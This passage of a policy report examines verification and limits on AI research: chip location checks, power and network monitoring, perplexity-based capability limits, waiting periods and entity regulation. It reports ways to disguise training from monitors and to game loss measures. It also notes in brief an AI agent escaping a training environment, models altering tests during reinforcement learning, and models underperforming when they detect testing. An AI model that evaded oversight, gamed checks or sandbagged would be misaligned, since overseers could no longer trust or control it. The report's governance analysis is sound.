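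A looser definition that exempted anything with a safety purpose would protect these projects, but it would also give companies a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want accounting standards that leave little room for gaming and don't discourage responsible efforts to reduce risk, two aims that conflict here. SB 27's reports would divide compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, so somebody would have to decide where each mixed project belongs.

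The best compromise is probably to exempt a short list of activities that auditors can easily recognise, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and count everything else that improves a model towards the cap. Safety researchers who mainly need time to think would still benefit from a year's delay, but those who need large experiments on the newest models would slow down about as much as everyone else.

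## What can chip-level verification show about AI research?

A cap on research compute relies on logs that the company writes itself. *Workload verification* means checking what a set of chips is doing without relying on the operator's reports. Researchers designed most verification methods to detect one very large training run, which is the easiest kind of work to find. Software-led progress depends more on small experiments and AI systems that do research, and the same methods reveal much less about those.

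Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use in April 2026. The table applies those ratings to the main proposals. "Near-term" means the mechanism still needs engineering work but no new science.

| Mechanism | What it measures | What it can prove | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | How quickly a chip answers a signal | The chip is within a certain distance of a known place | Near-term |
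| Records signed by the chip | Operations performed, or snapshots of a model | How much work the chip did, and perhaps on which model | Needs research |
| Limits on links between chips | Data passing between groups of chips | The groups could not easily train one large model together | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative inside the chip |
| Workload classification | Power use and network traffic | The chip was probably training a model, running one or doing something else | Usable now if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term |
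| Re-running samples | Whether a repeated job gives the declared result | The declared work really took place | Needs research |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Everything that enters or leaves the chip | Detailed claims about how a company trained or used a model | Needs research |

### Where the chips are

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. So if a chip sold to a data centre in Singapore answers a server there within two milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because busy networks also cause delays. The method depends on the secret key, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main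 security problem.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia says its chips can already gather the necessary data. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that supporters have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. CSET proposes that an independent organisation run the servers and send inspectors to follow up suspicious results. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring machines confirm that they are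 still together without revealing where they are.

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could accept "periodic" inspections instead of a location signal, and the bill doesn't say that these must be unannounced. The bill also doesn't require a kill switch or a system that disables chips outside an approved area, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page that supports the bill.

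The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. In November, negotiators were still deciding whether to include the measure in the annual defence bill.

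Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip was doing. The Act also covers only chips that go abroad, so it would not apply to the American data centres of companies such as OpenAI. Its main value for workload verification is indirect, because inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about.

### What a chip can record about its own work

An H100 already counts its operations and memory reads. But Nvidia built those counters to help engineers find faults, and they aren't secure against the chip's owner, whereas a regulator needs a record the owner can't rewrite.

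In the usual proposal, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip runs only approved control software. During training, that software regularly calculates a *hash* of the model, a short code that changes if any parameter changes but doesn't reveal the parameters. The chip signs each hash with its key. Inspectors later choose some chips at random, and the company has to produce a training history that matches the hashes from those chips.

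Random sampling works well for detecting large jobs but poorly for small ones. Suppose a company uses 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips for an undeclared training run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one chip used in the run. If the run uses only eight chips, that chance falls to 2.4 percent, and inspectors would have to check about 31,000 chips to restore it to 95 percent.

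*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEGs) would give this task to the tamper-resistant second processor that Aarne and Petrie propose. This *guarantee processor* would check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and erase its secret keys if somebody broke its seal. Because it would account for all the chip's work, it could in principle also prove that the chip had not done something, such as take part in a training run above a certain size.

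Rival governments would all have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build its own. Every message would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They also propose thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, there would be a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of them.

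Ansari argues that such hardware can be breakable as long as cheating costs a company more than compliance and tampering by a government leaves evidence. A well-equipped state could probably alter individual chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. A flaw introduced at the factory would be much more serious because it could affect a whole production run.

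None of this hardware is ready for frontier training. Ansari found that the secure mode on existing AI chips did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips. Some proposals would also have chips enforce rules, for example by stopping after a set number of operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such caps in a plan for pausing AI development, but acknowledges that some of its mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that need modified hardware.

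### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical without looking at code. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections outside it. If each chip produced 500 tokens a second at four bytes per token, a group serving customers would send out only about a quarter of a megabyte a second.

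Training one model across several groups of chips requires far more traffic, because the chips have to exchange updates to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at one byte per parameter, each exchange is 100 gigabytes. A link limited to 10 megabytes a second would take 2.8 hours to carry it, whereas chips in an ordinary large run exchange updates about once a second.

Some training methods need much less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. If they can, the links would have to be even slower, which would start to affect services that handle video or other large files.

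Limits on the data links out of a group of chips would barely restrict small experiments. A group of 128 H100s could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper in 13 minutes without sending any data outside the group. AI researchers would also be hard to restrict this way, because they mostly exchange text and code, which the links have to carry anyway to serve customers.

### What power use and network traffic reveal

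A chip draws power in different patterns when it trains a model than when it runs one (inference). Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that weren't used to develop it. It identified training mainly by the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters, which doesn't happen during inference.

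The classifier worked well against three of four attempts to disguise training. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, until Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that raised this to at least 98 percent. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports similar accuracy on nine types of chip using measurements from the chips themselves, but detection fell to 43 percent for the hardest disguise. This method needs no sensors, but the operator's own software reads the measurements and could falsify them.

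Inspectors can instead use a sensor to detect anything that doesn't match the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which the supply current of one H200 was recorded while it was idle or running a model, and software then flagged any other pattern. The software caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of testing, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on a complete, uncorrupted recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording usually causes constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but a corrupted one can make the monitor miss training without any warning.

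One false alarm every 8.8 hours is an excellent rate for one chip, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips it would give inspectors about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could respond only when many chips raised the alarm together. That would work for a large training run, but an eight-chip experiment would be easy to miss.

Installing a sensor on every chip would also be a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore tests whether one meter could detect a large training run from a building's total power use. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange updates, so power use rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. With a full day of data, it detected at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise.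 Smaller training experiments suggested that this disguise would require roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

Those results are impressive for a single meter, but they come from simulated data centres. The simulations also treated small training jobs as harmless, including four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the case where nothing was wrong. The method distinguishes a dominant training run from a dominant inference job, so it would miss much of the work that matters for algorithmic research.

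Network traffic is another source of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on a data centre's external connection that would record hashes of all traffic without storing the content. Inspectors could later check whether the declared inputs and outputs matched the hashes. The device would not directly stop secret work inside the building, but it would make the results harder to take out.

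### Re-running a sample of the work

Power sensors can identify training, but they can't show which model the company trained or how. Inspectors can check this by re-running some of the work. The operator first declares every job and submits hashes of its code, data and results, so it can't change them later. Inspectors then choose some jobs, or short parts of them, and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared job probably took place.

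The inspectors also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. If they know the data centre's total capacity and have confirmed how almost all of it was used, too little remains for a large secret run. Suppose they have verified 99 percent of the work on 100,000 H100s over 100 days. The remaining 1 percent could supply about 3.5×10²⁴ operations, far below the American threshold of 10²⁶. But that would still be enough to repeat the transformer paper's experiments about 86,000 times.

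Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine such checks with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They think states could eventually build several independent layers of verification, each strong enough to work alone. They limit that conclusion to work using thousands of chips for months, and say operators will probably be able to get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

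The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic and re-runs work on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The start-up Lucid Computing has a similar testbed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. These pilots should provide much better evidence than simulations, but a rack is tiny compared with a frontier data centre.

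### One data centre with three kinds of work

Suppose an AI company has 100,000 H100s in one data centre. It uses 80,000 for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes about five weeks. Another 8,000 run a thousand small experiments, each on eight chips. The last 12,000 run an existing model, with 6,000 serving customers and 6,000 running AI systems that do the company's research. If each of those 6,000 research chips runs ten AI researchers, the company has 60,000 AI researchers.

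Location checks would confirm that the chips were in the building. The table shows what an inspector could learn from the other mechanisms if they all worked as intended.

| Mechanism | Large training run | Small experiments | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records signed by chips | One job that reaches 10²⁶ operations | A thousand jobs, all far below any threshold | A model is running |
| Links limited to groups of 128 chips | The run becomes impractical | No effect | Little or no effect |
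| Power meter for the building | A clear cycle about once a second | Hidden in the background | Looks like customer service |
| Power sensor on each chip | Training | Training, but not what the experiment tests | Looks like customer service |
| Re-running samples | Code, data and finished model | Code and data for the experiments sampled | Questions and answers, if inspectors may read them |
| FlexHEGs | Total compute, with proof of the code and data used | The same, but somebody has to judge the purpose | Which model ran, and how much |

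Every mechanism except the location check would help with the large run. The experiments are harder to recognize because a company also trains small models for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to a customer's documents. An inspector who knows that eight chips are training something still has to read the code to find out whether it contains a new method.

Models doing AI research are the hardest to identify, because the chips do the same kind of calculation whether a customer asks a model to fix a program or the company asks it to improve a training method. A record of outside traffic provides a clue, since answers to customers leave the data center and much of the internal work doesn't have to. But companies also use their models internally for accounting or legal work, and some customers do AI research themselves.

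If the large run ends and the company gives the run's 80,000 chips to its AI researchers, their number rises from 60,000 to 860,000. An inspector with only power sensors would see training fall from 88 percent of the chips to 8 percent, and inference rise to 92 percent. If the government's rule limits training, the company would seem to comply better than before, even though its research workforce has grown fourteenfold.

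The difficulty of telling research apart from serving customers also affects California's planned cap and IFP's conditional approach. Rodriguez and Cox describe an international plan for slowing AI development and mention compute budgets, such as 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for research and development. They also mention equipment that would restrict existing chips to inference, but AI researchers use inference too.

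The line between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers before the developer updates its parameters. Ansari warns that classifiers may become less reliable as training and inference grow more alike.

### Checking the content of the work

Telling AI research apart from other inference requires examining what the model is doing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that software could screen every prompt, answer and tool use for signs of prohibited research. AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, so adding this one should be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to an outside inspector that the screening covers every relevant chip and that nobody has disguised the work.

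A stricter rule would allow chips to run only approved models that can't do dangerous research. An inspector could then check which model was running without reading the conversations. But Scher notes that nobody can reliably prove that a model lacks an ability. The best models for research are often also the best at ordinary programming, so a strict list of approved models could take valuable products away from customers.

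Scher's idea of reviewing the methods in large training runs seems more promising. Companies would submit their training code, and inspectors would check whether it used new methods that mattered for frontier AI. Inspectors would see a method when a company tried to use it at scale, so they would not need to find the eight chips on which somebody discovered it. Since methods like the transformer are useful mainly in large runs, these reviews could block a lot of progress even if many experiments went unnoticed.

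The review would miss methods that work well on small, unmonitored clusters. It would also struggle to detect improvements in training data, which were the main source of progress in Patel and Han's small experiments. An inspector can see a new algorithm in the code, but can't easily tell an important improvement in the data from an ordinary change of dataset.

Every check on content also depends on finding the chips. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s' worth of hardware, which Scher describes as "small enough to be effectively undetectable". Scher argues that once AI systems can do the research alone, a secret project needs only compute. Until then, it also needs skilled people, who may talk or attract attention.

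### Secrets, privacy and chips already in use

Inspectors who re-run a company's work may learn its most valuable secrets. Suppose engineers could limit leaks from the inspectors' computers to 1,000 bits a second. Stealing a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would then take about 250 years, but stealing a 30-kilobyte description of a new training method would take four minutes. The faster software improves, the more such a method is worth, so companies would have more reason to resist the checks that reveal most about their research.

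Amodo proposes agreeing on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check, while companies keep everything else private. For example, a company could prove that it was running a particular model that had passed certain tests. This works well when the rule is equally narrow. A claim that none of the work was AI research is much broader, and checking it could require access to millions of conversations.

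Those conversations may contain customers' medical questions or business plans. Automated screening could limit how many conversations people read, but customers would have to trust whoever controlled it. Ansari points out that stronger privacy generally weakens verification, and that moving data between Europe and America raises legal problems. Power sensors are much less intrusive because they don't record what anyone writes, but that also means they can't identify research.

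Governments would also object to some of the hardware, because chips that need regular permission from abroad to keep working give the countries that make them power over everyone who buys them. Mechanisms that only report are easier to accept, though a state may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre that does military work.

Chips already in use lack the new security features. If total AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip had the features, today's chips would make up only about 2 percent of the total after four years. But many of them would probably still work, and a small research project needs very few. A government that froze chip sales to slow AI development would also delay the arrival of chips it could verify.

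The features don't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If work started in December 2026, they would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and late 2034. A burst of software progress could easily be over by then.

Governments that wanted verification sooner would have to add equipment to existing chips. Power sensors and network recorders are the most obvious candidates. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of a FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But FlexHEGs were still at an early design stage when Ansari reviewed them in April 2026.

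## Can limits be set on capability instead of compute?

A capability limit applies whether a developer reaches it with more chips or better algorithms. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, one with 2×10²⁶ FLOP and the other with 2×10²⁵ FLOP and methods ten times as efficient. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers only the first company, while a capability limit covers both. Nobody has to lower the capability limit as algorithms improve, or work out whether hardware or software drove the gains.

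Enforcing a capability limit would still get harder over time. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach the limit, it would apply to more developers, and officials might not know about all of them. Officials also need access to a model to measure its capability, whereas they can trace chips through sales records. Capability limits therefore work best for a few large, known developers.

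### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

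Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The table converts the OpenAI losses listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), assuming, as is usual, that they use natural logarithms. The probabilities are geometric averages.

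| Loss | Perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI links it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% | Further "transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki singles out the range in the last row. He doesn't know which new abilities will appear there and warns that developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects current auditing methods to work less well in that range, and models to detect more often that they are being tested. OpenAI could reach that range soon. At the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with 2.7 years at the earlier rate.

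However, Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The milestone is also vague. Commenting on a LessWrong post about the proposal, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, companies would have to stop indefinitely or accept a weaker milestone.

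Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out two principles for limiting capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. One is that the limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people can rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The other is that a developer should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

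Altman and Brockman argue that the rules have to be shared, because otherwise careful companies fall behind. They say OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't give a number for the first limit, or say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking it.

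They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but it is an awkward measure for a limit defined relative to human ability. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 how far a model exceeds people at, say, biology or persuasion. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Whoever set the limit would therefore have to choose a number without knowing which abilities it would prevent.

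### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

The most serious is that loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

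| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

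Outsiders can't reproduce these scores. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's public ones, according to the explainer *Epoch AI*. Benchmarks also tend to use problems whose answers a computer can check. These suit reasoning models such as o3, so the index may understate what GPT-4.5 could do. But the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is probably too large for this bias to explain fully.

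Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily game the measure. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports his argument that changes to training could worsen the loss at almost no cost and without weakening the model. For example, a company could train its model to reserve 10 percent of its probability for meaningless tokens. Every correct token would then get 90 percent of its former probability, which would raise a loss of 0.69 to 0.80. During use, ordinary software could discard the meaningless tokens and restore the original predictions.

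An auditor who read the code would spot that trick, but other changes are harder to judge. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover ask what should happen if a company changes its tokenizer or trains its model to predict several tokens at once. Either change might worsen the loss for a legitimate reason. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to see whether it has hidden abilities. The auditors would need to be skilled and have access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

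The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A badly designed training task can reward the wrong behaviour. For instance, if a coding task rewards any program that passes a set of tests, a model may learn to alter the tests. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

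Pachocki partly anticipated this criticism. He acknowledges in his essay that loss doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, is hard to compare between companies and doesn't correspond to any specific test. He also acknowledges that nobody knows how low it can go. He wants limits to use other measurements too, but defends loss by arguing that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining.

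The effectiveness of a loss limit therefore depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve a model without better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough to turn into superhuman AI researchers this way. Those models could then probably build even more capable AI without crossing the limit. If this is right, a loss limit would not restrict the most important part of software-led acceleration. If reinforcement learning soon stops producing improvements, the limit would be much more effective.

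### Why companies' losses are not comparable

Companies split text into tokens differently, so equally good models can have very different losses per token. Suppose one company's tokenizer treats "unhappiness" as a single token, and another's splits it into "un", "happi" and "ness". Both models give the whole word a probability of 12.5 percent. The first model's loss is −ln(0.125), or 2.08, on one token. The second model gives each of the three pieces a probability of 50 percent, which multiplies to 12.5 percent, but its loss is 0.69 per token. A rule setting a minimum loss of 0.70 per token would block the second model and leave the first far from the limit.

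Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem much closer to a fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that the proposal was not that specific and that adjusting for the difference would be easy. Measuring loss per letter would work in the example, because both models have a loss of about 0.19 per letter on the 11-letter word.

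According to oaoage, the two companies also use different test texts, so only the slopes of their loss curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. The organisation would have to run the test itself and keep the text secret, because a company that wanted a low loss for publicity could train on it. The difference in test texts is therefore a much smaller obstacle than reinforcement learning.

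### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A limit on finished models doesn't stop companies from looking for better algorithms. Over an 18-month limit, training methods would become 5.2 times as efficient if efficiency tripled each year, or 32 times as efficient if it grew tenfold each year. Once the limit ended, or a company decided to break it, the next large run could use all those improvements at once. Lorica also notes Anthropic's concern that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

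Larsen and colleagues call these stored gains an *overhang*. Somebody could also steal the methods and use them where the limit didn't apply. For this reason, Stein-Perlman thinks capability limits are a fundamentally bad way to slow AI, and prefers caps on research compute or delays before companies use new models.

But the alternatives also build up an overhang. A cap on research compute leaves a company with chips that it can quickly move back to research, and a delay leaves it with a finished model ready to use. Larsen and colleagues prefer other measures but support a perplexity limit on balance, because it would make things worse only if catching up later did more harm than the extra time did good. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

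### Amodei's waiting period

Another option is to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that includes such a limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

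The wait is one of five proposed requirements. Parekh's *AI* (2026) explains that companies would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A separate rule would block models that reached capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This rule is close to OpenAI's proposal. The requirements would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

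Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

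A 60-day wait doesn't delay research by 60 days, because the company can keep using its previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days costs

W × (1 − 1/s) days,

provided that the next model would not be ready before the wait ended.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
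| 1.25× | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2× | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10× | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

These delays add up over successive models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) runs the proposal through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". The figures depend on the model's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but the simple formula gives the same reason to expect a modest effect.

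Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude models would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. On the unrealistic assumption that research stopped completely during every wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

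The 60-day wait would have more effect if progress became extremely fast. Every model doing AI research would be at least 60 days old, so a cycle of AI improving AI that could otherwise repeat weekly would repeat about six times a year. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. A company could still reduce the compute its older model needs, and so run more AI researchers on the same chips.

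A law would also have to define "significantly more capable." If the wait applied only to models that scored at least five points higher than the one before, a company could avoid it by training a series of models that each gained four points. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every new model with the best one that had already completed the wait. They would also have to cover unfinished versions, or a company could use a model for research before officially completing its training.

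So a speed limit still needs some measure of capability. Kaplan proposes tracking loss along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks these measures could work with Amodei's waiting period.

### Comparing the four kinds of limit

Limits could also be based on tests for specific dangerous abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance abilities that would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills make biological weapons. Testers can then ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many succeed.

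The table compares these tests with the other three approaches. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Who measures | When the result is known | How a company could game it | What happens between measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Company, or an auditor with the pretrained model | During pretraining | Worsen predictions without weakening the finished model | Reinforcement learning adds abilities |
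| Capability index | Company or outside testers | Days or weeks after training | Make the model underperform | Better tools make the same model more useful |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Company or outside specialists | Weeks or months after training | Make little effort to bring out the ability | Abilities appear that nobody tested |
| Waiting period | Auditors who check records of internal use | When the wait starts | Split one advance into several small ones | Research continues with the previous model |

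A company can measure loss throughout pretraining and stop before crossing a limit. The other measurements come later, when the company already has a capable model that somebody could steal or misuse. Trials with people are especially slow and can be inconclusive. If 4 of 20 novices succeed without a model and 8 of 20 succeed with it, the difference could easily be chance.

Indices have to change as models improve. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent. Index makers can add harder tests, but a legal limit would then depend on how they linked the new tests to the old ones. A company close to the limit would have good reason to dispute their choices.

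Companies normally want high test scores because they attract customers, but under any capability limit, a company close to the limit would want low ones. However, companies already advertise their index scores, so a company that scored low for regulators would have to explain why it sold the same model as the best available. A model that recognised a test might also underperform without anybody asking it to. Such underperformance is less likely to distort pretraining loss, because the model is only predicting text.

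Of the four, only dangerous-capability tests directly measure what a government is trying to prevent, but they cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Loss is a better sign that a model may have unexpected abilities, and it probably works better as an alarm than as a fixed limit. A rule could require extensive tests once training loss fell below an agreed level, before the company started reinforcement learning. Companies would have less reason to manipulate the loss figure if crossing the level led to tests instead of a ban. Testers would have to examine the model again after reinforcement learning, before the company could use it for its own research.

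## What can rules on companies do that chip rules cannot?

*Entity-based regulation* imposes duties on a company based on its size, research spending or activities, regardless of how much compute it uses to train a particular model. American banks and insurers already face such rules. They would still cover an AI company that improved its models on chips it already had. They could also cover work that involves no large training run, such as using AI systems to do research. But officials would learn mainly what the company chose to measure and disclose.

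### Why regulate the company instead of the model?

Suppose a company trains a model above a compute threshold and uses it to discover a better design. It then trains a second model with that design, using too little compute to cross the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the law should cover the second model because the first helped to invent it. If so, lawmakers would have to decide how much help counts, and whether the law also covers a third model that the second helps to invent. A company whose AI systems did most of its research would raise these questions with almost every new model. Lawmakers could avoid them by regulating the company instead of individual models.

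Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies resemble banks more than drug makers. A drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can judge each product separately. But bad management can make a bank's safe product risky overnight, so regulators have to watch the bank itself. Many dangers in AI also come from how a company works. It might guard a powerful new algorithm badly or overlook a saboteur on its staff. It might run hundreds of small models that are more dangerous together than any one of them is alone.

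Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research towards general-purpose AI last year, or plans to this year. The figure is illustrative. They expect a spending test to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. A spending test also avoids discouraging companies from looking for dangerous abilities in their models, as a rule would if its duties began only when a company found one.

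Laws about models usually require a company to report when it releases a new one. But companies constantly adjust models, combine them and add tools, so the law would need a workable definition of "new". Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report regularly on new abilities in anything they are training, storing or using, and file an extra report if they make a major decision between regular reports. Officials would then hear about models that a company keeps for its own research, as well as those it sells.

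### Who escapes and who gets caught

A small firm with unusually efficient methods could escape a test of company size. At the rental prices assumed earlier, $50 million buys a training run of 3.6×10²⁵ operations. If the firm's methods were three times as efficient as its rivals', its model would match one that its rivals trained with about 10²⁶ operations. A firm that spent little on other research would be far below the $1 billion test.

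Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still create distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Goemans and colleagues add that entity-based rules work poorly for open-weight models and for projects spread across so many organisations that nobody is clearly responsible.

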